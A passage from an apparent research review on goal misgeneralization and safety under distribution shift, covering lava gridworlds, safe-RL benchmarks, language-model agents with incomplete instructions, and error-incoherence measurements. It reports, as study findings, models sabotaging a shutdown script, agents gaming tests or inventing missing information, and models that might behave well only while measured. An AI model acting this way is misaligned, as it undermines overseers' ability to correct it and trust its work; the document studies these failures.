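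The trained agents showed the same general pattern. When both goals shared a colour or shape, that feature became more valuable and the new feature gained less value than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the goals could change an agent's preferences considerably. But over the whole data set, a model that left out the order of the stages predicted behaviour nearly as well as the full model, while one that used only the last stage did worse.

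The share of distinguishing levels in the final stage of training can therefore be misleading. An agent that has already learned a proxy might need more of these levels than one trained from scratch. The grid experiments can't show how many more, because every agent in them was trained from scratch. Developers could measure this for their own system by planting a proxy in earlier training and varying how often later training contradicts it, though a proxy that nobody had noticed could still have a different threshold.

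## Dangerous and harmless failures in levels with hazards

A mouse that gets lost in an ordinary maze only fails to reach the cheese, but an agent that has lost its skill can do damage in a level with lava or traffic. Its average return may not show how much. Langosco and colleagues argue that an incapable agent poses only a risk of accidents. To test that claim, researchers have to count accidents separately from task failures.

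A branch of the field called safe reinforcement learning does this. Besides the reward, the designers define a cost, which goes up whenever the agent does something dangerous, such as touching an obstacle. Training then looks for a policy π that solves

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R and J_C are the expected total reward and cost, and d is the cost the designers will tolerate. If researchers record both scores in changed levels, they can see whether an agent loses its skill at the task, its caution or both.

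### Lava in new gridworlds

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, made an early count of this kind. Their levels were 5-by-5 grids with walls, one goal and one square of lava. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for stepping on the lava, and either event ended the episode. If neither happened within 50 steps, the episode ended with zero reward. The researchers recorded each level as solved, timed out or catastrophic, and regarded a timeout as an acceptable failure.

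Kenton and colleagues trained agents with deep Q-learning until performance on the training grids stopped improving. Even agents that were perfect in training failed in some new grids, and they often ended up in the lava instead of running out of time. This still happened after training on 1,000 grids. The researchers plot the rates as curves and don't state percentages.

Two remedies reduced the number of catastrophes. One was an ensemble, in which the agent averaged the predictions of nine separately trained networks before choosing a move. The other was a "blocker", a classifier trained on past moves to recognize those that lead straight into lava. When the blocker rejected a move, the agent tried its next best one, and if it rejected every move, the episode ended.

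When trained on more than 100 grids, agents with a blocker solved fewer new levels than agents without one, possibly because the blocker rejected too many safe moves. In a hypothetical example, an agent solves 80 of 100 levels and dies in 15 without a blocker, but solves 75 and dies in 5 with one. The blocker lowers the agent's success rate, but most people would prefer the agent with the blocker if the hazards were real.

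Kenton and colleagues also compared agents that saw the whole grid with agents that saw only a 3-by-3 patch and had to explore. Agents with the full view solved more new levels, but both kinds ended in lava about equally often. Every episode ended in success, lava or a timeout, so the additional successes must mainly reflect fewer timeouts.

### Lava in CoinRun

The same researchers then tried a simplified CoinRun in which lava was the only obstacle. They trained five PPO agents on each of four sets of levels, ranging in size from 10 to 200 levels. Combining the five agents, by majority vote or by averaging, did not significantly reduce catastrophes in new levels, although it helped slightly when the agents had trained on 10 levels.

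Kenton and colleagues suspect that the delay between mistake and accident explains the difference. In the gridworld, a dangerous move always puts the agent in lava one step later. In CoinRun, an agent can jump and land in lava several steps later, and it can't change course in the air.

The reward may also have encouraged risky jumps. The agent received 5 for reaching the coin and −5 for either touching lava or running out of time. Suppose an agent in front of a pit has a probability p of clearing it and then reaching the coin. Jumping has an expected reward of 5p − 5(1 − p), or 10p − 5, which is better than the −5 for waiting whenever p is above zero. If timeouts had carried no penalty, as in the gridworld, jumping would have been worthwhile only when p was above one half. So although the researchers regarded timeouts as acceptable, some deaths in lava may have followed jumps that were reasonable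 under this reward.

They also tested whether the agents could call for human help in time. Their warning signal was

U = αμ + βσ

where μ is the average of the five critics' predictions of future reward, σ is the spread between them, and α and β are weights. In 1,000 new levels, the spread helped predict a catastrophe one step ahead when the agents had trained on 10 levels. It helped less when the researchers looked further ahead or trained the agents on more levels. A warning one step before the lava would often come when the agent was already in the air.

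### Reaching the goal and causing damage

Three outcomes are enough when any contact with a hazard ends the episode, but in many other tasks an agent can cause damage and still succeed.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulated robot that travels from goal to goal among hazards. A PPO agent trained without regard to cost drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals in one episode. An agent trained to limit its cost went around most of them and still reached 31. The first agent's violations were skilful, but they aren't evidence of goal misgeneralization, because its reward didn't depend on the hazards and nothing had changed since training.

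Robots that follow written instructions show a similar gap. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) tests vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Fifteen of these models succeeded in more than 90% of tabletop tasks, yet 18–28% of their episodes were unsafe, for instance because the robot pressed too hard or disturbed other objects. Since fewer than 10% of episodes failed, at least 8% of all episodes were both successful and unsafe. In kitchen tasks, robots broke at least one safety rule in 38–56% of their successful attempts.

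Both comparisons show why a high success rate in new levels is little evidence of safety, though neither involves a shift. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained simulated cars on recorded traffic scenes and tested them on held-out ones. Each car had nine seconds to reach the place a human driver had reached, and it could continue after hitting something or leaving the road. The table gives average percentages of cars in 10,000 training scenes and 10,000 held-out ones.

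| Outcome | Training scenes | Held-out scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 99.84% | 99.81% |
| Collided | 0.38% | 0.44% |
| Left the road | 0.26% | 0.31% |
| Missed the goal without a collision or leaving the road | 0.13% | 0.14% |

The differences between the two sets are small enough to be due to chance, so neither skill nor safety clearly got worse. In the held-out set, 0.19% of cars missed their goal, including 0.14% that did so harmlessly and about 0.05% that first collided or left the road. At least 0.44% of all cars collided or left the road, so about nine in ten of those must still have reached their goal.

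These incidents don't necessarily mean that the cars learned the wrong goal. Cornelisse and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.75 for a collision, so a car that could reach the goal only by hitting something once would earn 0.25, more than it would earn by stopping. Most of the incidents may instead have been driving errors, which the percentages don't separate from deliberate risks.

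### Comparing the loss of skill with the loss of safety

Ideally, researchers would test whether skill or safety degrades first by making a change gradually larger and recording both scores at each step. Most studies compare only familiar conditions with one changed set, so they can establish the order only if just one score has worsened.

The choice of scores matters too. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes a test in which robot policies learn from demonstrations with one set of obstacle layouts and then face obstacles in new places. The test measures how often the robot completes the task and how often it does so safely. A large gap between these rates means the robot often finishes but touches the obstacle on the way. If only the safe-completion rate falls, safety has degraded first. If both rates fall by the same amount, the robot may simply be finishing fewer tasks, and the rates don't show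 whether its failed attempts were dangerous.

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), agents keep training while their task changes. Agents trained with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a standard method that limits safety violations during each update, had a burst of violations when the task changed, although the definition of safety stayed the same. They were also earning more reward than agents trained with a method designed to preserve old constraints. This resembles a case where an agent stays competent but stops acting safely. However, the agents were still learning, so the result doesn't show how a finished policy would behave in new levels.

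### From simulation to real robots

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained policies in simulation and then ran them on a real race car and a four-legged robot. Policies trained with domain randomization met the safety limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both machines.

Their own method makes the policy avoid situations where the simulator is unreliable. During training, it replaces the cost c with

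c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ · v(s, a)

Here v measures how much the outcome of action a in situation s varies across several versions of the simulator, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The resulting policies stayed within the limit on both machines.

On the four-legged robot, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when they moved from simulation to reality, but only domain randomization broke the safety limit, so a larger loss of skill can't explain its extra danger. With domain randomization, the race car often overshot its target, so it earned less reward than the more cautious car and also violated the limit. Here, poor control probably contributed to both problems. The exact rates are uncertain because As and colleagues ran only five trials per policy on the car and ten on the robot.

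A third method, RAMU, lost much more skill on the four-legged robot, which followed commands in only about 12% of trials and fell in the rest. A robot that falls can damage itself or injure someone nearby, but the fall can be explained without assuming that falling was its goal.

### Changed physics and more obstacles

Safety-Gymnasium is a widely used set of simulated tasks in which robots move, push objects or press buttons while avoiding hazards. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) used it to test agents under unfamiliar physics. The agents trained with gravity, friction, mass and two other settings drawn from the range 0.3 to 1.7. They were then tested with values drawn from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5, and with more obstacles.

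Agents trained with CPO or Saute, which gives the agent a safety budget to track, had low costs in the test but also low returns. They had often earned little in training too, because the researchers had set the cost limit at zero, so the low test returns don't necessarily mean that skill degraded before safety. Some of these agents may have stayed safe because they did little. The results of the other standard methods varied widely between tasks and training runs.

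The added obstacles can also raise the cost without any loss of skill or caution, because an agent that moves exactly as well as before will touch hazards more often when there are more of them. The test doesn't separate this effect from the effect of the new physics. Kwon and colleagues plot averages for the training and test conditions, which show the trade-off between return and cost but not which one changed first.

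Their own agents did better on both scores. They estimated the current physics as they moved, and a "shield" replaced actions it predicted would be dangerous. Like the blocker in the gridworld, the shield acted only shortly before a danger, usually predicting one or two steps ahead.

### New patients

The most detailed numbers come from a medical simulator. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained agents to recommend insulin doses and meals to people with diabetes. They trained each policy on one simulated patient, the equivalent of a level, and tested it on nine others, whose bodies responded differently to insulin and food.

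Time in range is the share of time a patient's blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, so higher is better. The risk index measures danger, so lower is better.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk, training patient | Risk, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
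| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

The researchers required a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5. Seven algorithms met both requirements on the training patient but failed both on the new patients.

This is partly a result of how the scores work, because both come from the same glucose readings. At a glucose level of G, the risk is

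r = 10 · [1.509 · ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381)]²

The formula gives a risk of zero at about 112 mg/dL and about 7.7 at both 70 and 180, the edges of the target range. Risk keeps rising outside the range, so an agent that lets glucose drift out of it almost automatically raises its risk index.

Whether success or safety appears to degrade more can depend on the scale used to measure each. Across the seven algorithms, time in range fell by 10–14% of its original value and risk rose by 36–80%, which makes safety look more fragile. But time outside the range, which conveys the same information as time in range, rose by 49–110%.

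### What accidents say about goals

PCPO was the least capable of the eight algorithms and the most dangerous. It kept glucose in range less than 40% of the time even for the patient it had trained on, and its risk index on new patients was about three times as high as the other algorithms'. It had probably not learned to control glucose, and its high risk is no reason to think it was pursuing high or low glucose as a goal.

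Accidents can follow a regular pattern even when no wrong goal causes them. Kwon and colleagues also tested a fixed-rule safety system for the diabetes agents. It sometimes gave too much insulin for high glucose, which pushed glucose too low. It then recommended food, which pushed glucose up again, and the cycle repeated. Each rule reacted only to the latest reading, though an observer who saw the same harm recur might suspect a purpose.

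If the gridworld's generator places the goal and the lava by the same random rule, an agent that moves at random will reach the lava as often as the goal, so an agent that can't tell the two apart should also have many catastrophes. The ensemble's success also suggests that many of the errors were accidental, because averaging the networks would have preserved a wrong goal that most of them had learned. In one new grid that Kenton and colleagues show, an agent following one of the nine networks alone would have walked into the lava, but an agent following the average of all nine avoided it.

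The failure to reduce catastrophes in CoinRun doesn't prove the opposite. Five agents may all misjudge the same long jump because they trained on the same few levels, or all take the same risk because of the reward.

Langosco and colleagues' claim that capability failures risk only accidents is right about the kind of harm, but those accidents are not always minor or rare. In Shah and colleagues' sphere world, an agent that did nothing useful was almost harmless, but in the lava grid a clumsy agent can reach the worst possible outcome in a single step. The harm from incompetence depends on how close the hazards are and whether inaction is safe.

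However, these tests don't refute the argument that competent failures can be worse. A 5-by-5 grid contains no disaster that takes skill to cause, so a competent agent with a wrong goal could do no more harm there than a clumsy one. A proper test would need levels in which some harmful outcomes are hard to reach, such as a dangerous machine behind several locked doors. An agent that had learned to open every door might reach the machine every time, while a wandering agent rarely would.

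Damage alone doesn't show that an agent has learned the wrong goal, because a robot that slips into an obstacle and one that seeks it out can have the same number of collisions. Researchers could first check whether the agent avoids a hazard that blocks its way to the intended goal. If it does, but then repeatedly takes a longer or harder route to the same hazard in changed levels, lack of skill becomes a poor explanation.

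## Language-model agents in changed environments

A CoinRun agent learns both its skills and its goal from one reward signal in one game. A large language model is a network that has learned to predict huge amounts of text, and an agent built on one has many skills before anyone rewards it for acting. It receives each new goal as a written instruction. Developers may then add reinforcement learning, in which the model reads a description of its situation, outputs an action as text and receives a reward for finishing the task.

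Skills that a language-model agent learned from general text might still work after changes that would make a network trained on one game fail. That could leave more room for failures in which the agent competently pursues the wrong goal. But an agent that reads its goal has less need to infer one from reward, which could make such failures less likely unless the instruction is incomplete or the agent ignores part of it.

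### Training in one environment and testing in another

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), Xi, Guo and colleagues trained two small versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model from 2024, in five text environments. The agent searches an online shop for a product in WebShop, answers questions using a search engine in SearchQA, crafts Minecraft items in TextCraft, and does household chores in ALFWorld. The fifth environment, BabyAI, is a grid world. The agent makes eight attempts at each task, and the training algorithm, GRPO, strengthens the ones that score above the group's average, so it needs no critic.

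The researchers first tested whether skill carries over to harder tasks in the same environment. They classified tasks as easy or hard by how well the untrained 7-billion-parameter model did on them. The table shows that model's average scores on hard tasks, out of 100. The scores for SearchQA, TextCraft and ALFWorld are success rates. WebShop and BabyAI use finer-grained rewards, so their scores may include partial credit.

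| Environment | Before training | After training on easy tasks | After training on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

On hard tasks, agents trained only on easy tasks scored within ten points of those trained on hard ones. In TextCraft, agents trained on easy tasks scored 98.2 on easy tasks and 47.4 on hard ones. Training on hard tasks raised the hard-task score only to 57.3, so most of the drop reflects the tasks' difficulty rather than their unfamiliarity.

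Results differed when agents moved to a different environment. The next table gives the same model's scores on all tasks. Its third column averages the scores of the four agents that had each trained in one of the other environments.

| Test environment | Before training | Trained elsewhere | Trained here |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 28.6 | 32.5 | 86.5 |
| SearchQA | 31.2 | 31.1 | 46.1 |
| TextCraft | 33.6 | 37.8 | 80.9 |
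| ALFWorld | 26.6 | 25.1 | 92.0 |
| BabyAI | 67.0 | 77.6 | 88.8 |

Training raised the agent's score by an average of about 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in others. In 5 of the 20 pairings of a training environment with an unfamiliar one, the agent did worse in the unfamiliar environment than it had before training. Its competence in a new environment therefore came mostly from the original language model, whereas a network trained from scratch in one game has no earlier training to draw on.

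The worst result came from the agent trained in BabyAI, whose WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI tells the agent which actions are available at each step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent came to depend on this help and struggled to produce valid actions in other environments. Proxy goals also arise from habits that help only in training, but in this case the result was incompetence.

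Xi and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5-mini, sort the agents' failures into eight types. In WebShop, agents trained there contradicted themselves or forgot what they had done in 4.3% of failures, compared with 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere. An agent trained in ALFWorld got stuck in SearchQA, repeating nearly the same search until it failed. These look like capability failures, but the sorting could hardly have revealed goal misgeneralization, because none of the eight types was for pursuing a different goal. The nearest were misreading the instruction and violating a core requirement in favour of a minor one. The researchers also don't report comparing GPT-5-mini's labels with human ones.

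These five environments differ in almost everything, including their commands. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, made smaller changes, using a generator for the kind of systems that office software agents use. For example, the generator represents an online shop as a graph of data and the tools that connect them. Each new version adds a capability, creates a shortcut or removes something, and the generator updates the rest to match. They produced 200 versions of a shop, with 3,000 tasks, and 20 versions of an airline booking system, with 300 tasks.

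When agents could draw on memories from earlier versions, they often made fewer tool calls but completed less of their tasks. A likely explanation is that they followed outdated routines, but the score can't confirm this. It measures only the share of a task's stages that the agent completes, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that carried out an old routine smoothly from one that the change confused.

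### Instructions with something missing

Researchers can also remove information the agent needs while leaving the environment's commands unchanged. This resembles moving the coin, because the agent's skills are still usable but the obvious course of action is no longer the right one. *HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 such tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing SQL database queries. Each task has several gaps, contradictions or ambiguous requests. For example, one query asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can ask a simulated human, who answers only questions that address a specific gap.

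The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | SQL, full information | SQL, must ask | Software, full information | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

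A newer model, GPT-5.5, solved 29% of the tasks in the two areas combined, compared with 24% for Claude Opus 4.6. The scores with full information show that the models could do the underlying work. They usually failed because they guessed, asked the wrong questions, or recognized a problem and did nothing about it.

A language model then classified more than 3,600 failed attempts. Its main categories were poor use of tools, faulty logic and "alignment", which covers pursuing the wrong objective and making things up. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues give no overall share for wrong objectives, but their counts for the SQL tasks add up to 1,147 labels:

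| Type of failure in SQL tasks | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty logic | 754 | 65.7% |
| Poor use of tools | 201 | 17.5% |
| Alignment: redefined the goal from the start | 118 | 10.3% |
| Alignment: submitted work despite evidence that it was wrong | 58 | 5.1% |
| Alignment: invented missing information | 10 | 0.9% |
| Alignment: cut the task down or gamed the test | 6 | 0.5% |

The alignment category accounts for about 17% of the labels, but only the 10% in which the agent redefined the goal clearly fit a wrong objective. In one of these cases, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges but dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. This could reflect a stable preference for simpler questions or a single careless reading, and one attempt isn't enough to tell which.

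Wrong objectives are also hard to distinguish from faulty logic. In the GPT models, most logic failures came from a false belief that the agent then applied consistently. Suppose an agent decides that a quick pit stop is one under 25 seconds and writes a query that correctly applies that definition. One judge might call this a mistaken belief and another the wrong objective. The 10% figure is therefore rough even for these tasks, and it is a share of failures, not of all attempts.

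### How far to trust the labels

The judge that sorted these failures was Claude Sonnet 4. When the researchers ran it again on the same material, it agreed with itself with a kappa of 0.928. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate expected by chance. If two runs would agree on half the labels by chance, a kappa of 0.928 means that they agreed on 96.4%.

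This shows that the judge is consistent, but a judge that made the same mistake every time would have a perfect kappa. The researchers also read random samples of its labels and revised their instructions until they found no systematic disagreement, though they don't report how often it agreed with people. They report 97% precision and 91% recall for a different judge, which decides whether an agent's question addresses a gap.

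*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six leading models on finding the point where an agent's run went wrong. On software tasks, the two open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5-397B, found the exact place only 17.9% and 19.1% of the time, and the proprietary models also struggled. The models were better at deciding whether a whole run had succeeded, but each tended towards either false alarms or missed failures. Deciding whether a mistake was one of skill or of purpose may be easier than finding the exact step, but a model that can't find the mistake has little basis for classifying it.

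Shah and colleagues test whether a model has a capability by training it a little further, which requires no judge. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 120 tasks. It received a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each useless one, and a bonus for covering more of the gaps. After training, it asked better questions and solved more of the held-out tasks. Training on SQL also helped in software engineering, and vice versa. At least this model could learn to ask without much practice, so its earlier failures don't seem to reflect a deep lack of ability.

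In these tasks only the simulated human knows the missing facts, but *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts them where the agent can find them. In one example, a customer's checkout keeps timing out and the user asks for a feature that retries the payment. The records show that payments that time out have usually gone through, so an agent that follows the instruction literally will charge people twice. Each of the 64 tasks has five requirements, and the user's instruction never covers more than two.

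Eight leading models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, lost between 53 and 67 percentage points of success when they received the partial instruction instead of the full one. Missing any one of the five requirements fails the whole task, so the loss on each requirement may be smaller. For example, if a model met each requirement independently 95% of the time with the full instruction and 75% of the time with the partial one, its success rate would fall by about 54 points, from 77.4% (0.95^5) to 23.7% (0.75^5).

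Liu and colleagues attribute most failures to poor use of evidence and few to poor execution. Agents fixed the reported case but missed the general rule, or never opened the record that mattered. The payment agent may have overlooked a payment record simply because it was bad at investigating. Its error would be a competent failure if it had learned to "do what the instruction says", which would serve as a good proxy in any training task with a complete instruction. But the agents in the main test were explicitly told to treat the instruction as evidence and investigate, and those directions raised the share of requirements met by 16 to 34 points over literal obedience.

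### Splitting error into bias and variance

A different approach is to run the same model on the same task many times and measure how much its wrong outcomes vary. The idea goes back to a blog post by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who distinguished an AI that narrowly pursues the wrong goal from one whose behaviour serves no consistent goal. He called the second kind a "hot mess" and thought that people, despite their intelligence, often fit the description.

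Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this into a measurement, with Sohl-Dickstein as one of the team. They split a model's average error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour lies from the correct answer. Variance is how far its individual attempts scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total that comes from variance, summed over all the questions q in a test:

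Error-incoherence = Σ_q Variance(q) / Σ_q Error(q)

A value of 0 means the model makes the same error every time. Hägele and colleagues link high bias to consistent pursuit of the wrong objective and high variance to something like industrial accidents.

In this example, four hypothetical models each answer a four-option question 40 times, and the correct option is A. If p_c is the share of a model's answers that choose option c, and y_c is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, the squared-error version of the formula gives Bias² = Σ_c (y_c − p_c)² and Variance = 1 − Σ_c p_c².

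| Invented model | Answers A, B, C, D | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always picks B | 4, 36, 0, 0 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 10% |
| Spreads its wrong answers | 4, 12, 12, 12 | 1.08 | 0.72 | 1.80 | 40% |
| Guesses at random | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 50% |
| Nearly always right | 37, 1, 1, 1 | 0.0075 | 0.1425 | 0.15 | 95% |

The first two models are right equally often, and error-incoherence separates them as intended. The last two rows are more surprising, because pure guessing scores only 50% while the best model has the highest error-incoherence. With this version of the formula, a model that answers a question correctly a fraction a of the time can't score above (1 + a)/2, because its variance is at most 1 − a² and its error is 2(1 − a). A score of 90% therefore requires a model that is right at least 80% of the time. High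 error-incoherence means that the model's few errors are scattered, not that it behaves chaotically.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly measured distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares whole probability distributions. They found the same general patterns with squared error, so the example illustrates the idea fairly, though the exact limits would differ.

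### Longer reasoning and larger models

The tests used difficult science questions (the GPQA benchmark), general knowledge questions (MMLU), real software bugs (SWE-bench) and safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. Most tests used at least 30 samples per question. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

For each software bug, the researchers recorded which of the project's tests the agent's code passed. In an invented example with four tests, an agent that always fails the same test has an error of 0.25, all of it bias. An agent that fails one test chosen at random each time has the same error, but its bias² is 0.0625 and its variance is 0.1875, so its error-incoherence is 75%.

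The clearest finding was that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Models reason longer about hard questions, so difficulty could explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore split attempts at the same question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar in the two groups. This rules out differences between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning causes scattered errors, since a model may reason longer when it is already confused.

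A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it more. In a test with o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged and bias stayed the same, as theory predicts. With a bias² of 0.2 and a variance of 0.6, for example, averaging four answers would reduce the variance to 0.15 and error-incoherence from 75% to 43%. An agent can't average its attempts this way after it has deleted a file or sent a payment.

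Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every difficulty level. On easy questions, their remaining errors also became more consistent. On the hardest questions, consistency stayed level or fell, though the trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As these networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. They conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. If the same held for general-purpose AI, competent pursuit of a wrong goal would account for a smaller share of failures as models improved.

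That extrapolation goes well beyond the tests, which measured how errors divide on fixed benchmarks. No model was trained under one set of conditions and then tested under another, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether competence survives a change. Hägele and colleagues also split bias into a model's departure from its training objective and the difference between that objective and what people intended. Only the first part could include goal misgeneralization. They believe the second was negligible in their tasks but worry that it could dominate in very capable models whose designers rewarded the wrong thing.

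### When consistency and goals come apart

Lack of knowledge, without any goal, can make a model give the same wrong answer every time. If its training text contained a common chemistry error, the model may repeat that error in all 40 attempts, and the formula will yield almost pure bias.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares repeated runs by agents from 11 model families. When an agent always failed a task, it took a wrong path fairly consistently, which the study treats as a sign of missing capability. An agent's path varied most on tasks it sometimes solved, which the study treats as a sign of a capable agent drifting off course. Hägele and colleagues instead associate consistent failure with a wrong objective.

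Scoring can also make agents appear biased. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that agents were right on 82–87% of the tasks where they used at most two different sequences of actions, and on 41–65% of those where they used four or more. One annotator checked consistent answers that had been marked wrong and found that about 70% were real errors. The others were apparently marked wrong because their wording didn't match the expected answer. On hard tasks, three of the four models were less accurate when they were more consistent.

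An agent can have a stable goal even when its outcomes are inconsistent. For example, a CoinRun agent might always try to reach the far wall but have uneven skill. Suppose that in 40 attempts at a level with a moved coin, it reaches the wall 10 times, dies 10 times at each of three different obstacles, and never gets the coin. By the squared-error formula, its bias² is 1.25 and its variance is 0.75, so its error-incoherence is 37.5%. An agent with the same goal but enough skill to reach the wall every time would score 0.

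The agents-and-devices test uses the agent's path instead of the outcome, so it could detect that the clumsy agent keeps heading right. For a language model, researchers would need something similar, such as a record of whether its failed attempts were all aimed at the same result. Repeated sampling is still a useful first step because it identifies the tasks with steady errors. Researchers could then give the model the missing fact or skill. If the model still produced the same unwanted result, a lack of knowledge or skill would no longer explain it.

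### Objections and replies

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects first to the hot-mess study's use of the word "incoherence". It argues that readers will take the word to mean confused thinking, when the study measures only how much of a model's error comes from variance rather than bias. In the post's example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent, even though it almost never errs and nothing suggests that it couldn't pursue a goal. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

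The post also disputes the findings on scale. In the Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size for four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only for the hardest. The small networks that imitated an algorithm had high bias because they couldn't do the task, so the improvement with size is weak evidence about whether large models will have the wrong aims. The post accepts the result about longer reasoning.

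In a first reply, the study's side accepted some of this criticism, agreeing that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. They suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact description. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and in their updated blog post Hägele and colleagues call its relationship with model intelligence inconsistent.

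One of the team defended the central argument. He wrote that developers work hard to reduce the total number of errors, but nobody directly trains a model to make its errors more or less consistent, so it is worth measuring how consistent the remaining errors are. He argued that a model with low bias would be safer even if it sometimes pursued a wrong goal, because that goal would change between attempts. Another reader supported the link between bias and wrong goals by pointing to the CoinRun agent's consistent behaviour. A third replied that skilled behaviour is often deliberately varied. For example, a good poker player randomizes, and the formula would treat that as noise.

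The critic also objected that the study assumes models don't hide their aims. The other side replied that a model hiding its aims would consistently produce an unwanted result, which would show up as bias. But it would show up only if the model acted on its aims during the test. A model that behaved well whenever researchers were measuring it would add nothing to either term.

### A newer measurement

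*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) notes that even a perfectly coherent model may vary its answers because the question is ambiguous or because it has no preference. It cites an experiment in which models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. When other researchers later made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, most of the resistance disappeared.

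To avoid such cases, they wrote 175 short questions that are clear and either have high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They sampled each model 20 times per question in October 2026 or earlier that year, and Claude Opus 4.8 grouped the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. The score is the entropy of this grouping:

H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. If all 20 answers are compatible, H is 0. If one contradicts the other 19, H is about 0.20.

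Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06, the value expected if three questions in ten each had one dissenting answer. This is equivalent to about 1.06 equally common positions per question. Graham and colleagues also reanalysed the hot-mess study's raw data and found that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend from error-incoherence.

These results are consistent with the finding about long tasks. The new questions are short, and the score counts contradictions whether or not the answers are right, so a model that was always wrong in the same way would look perfectly coherent. Graham and colleagues designed the test to flag only glaring cases of incoherence and don't claim it proves that leading models are coherent. The results do suggest that some of the variation in earlier studies came from the questions.

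The models that did badly were ones researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, so they could study what a misaligned AI might be like. One, trained on insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of itself when asked 20 times who it was. Another is known for claiming to be Adolf Hitler, but it was just as likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who it was. A high rate of alarming answers from such a model is therefore poor evidence that it has a stable wrong goal.

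Some of these models had also lost skill. The one trained on insecure code scored 16 points lower than its parent on school mathematics problems, and one trained to exploit scoring rules scored 20 points lower. These were the two most inconsistent models in the study, so their contradictions may partly result from lost ability. Mixing ordinary material into the training data restored consistency in two other models, which had learned to give politically slanted answers about economics, though the study included only a few such trials.
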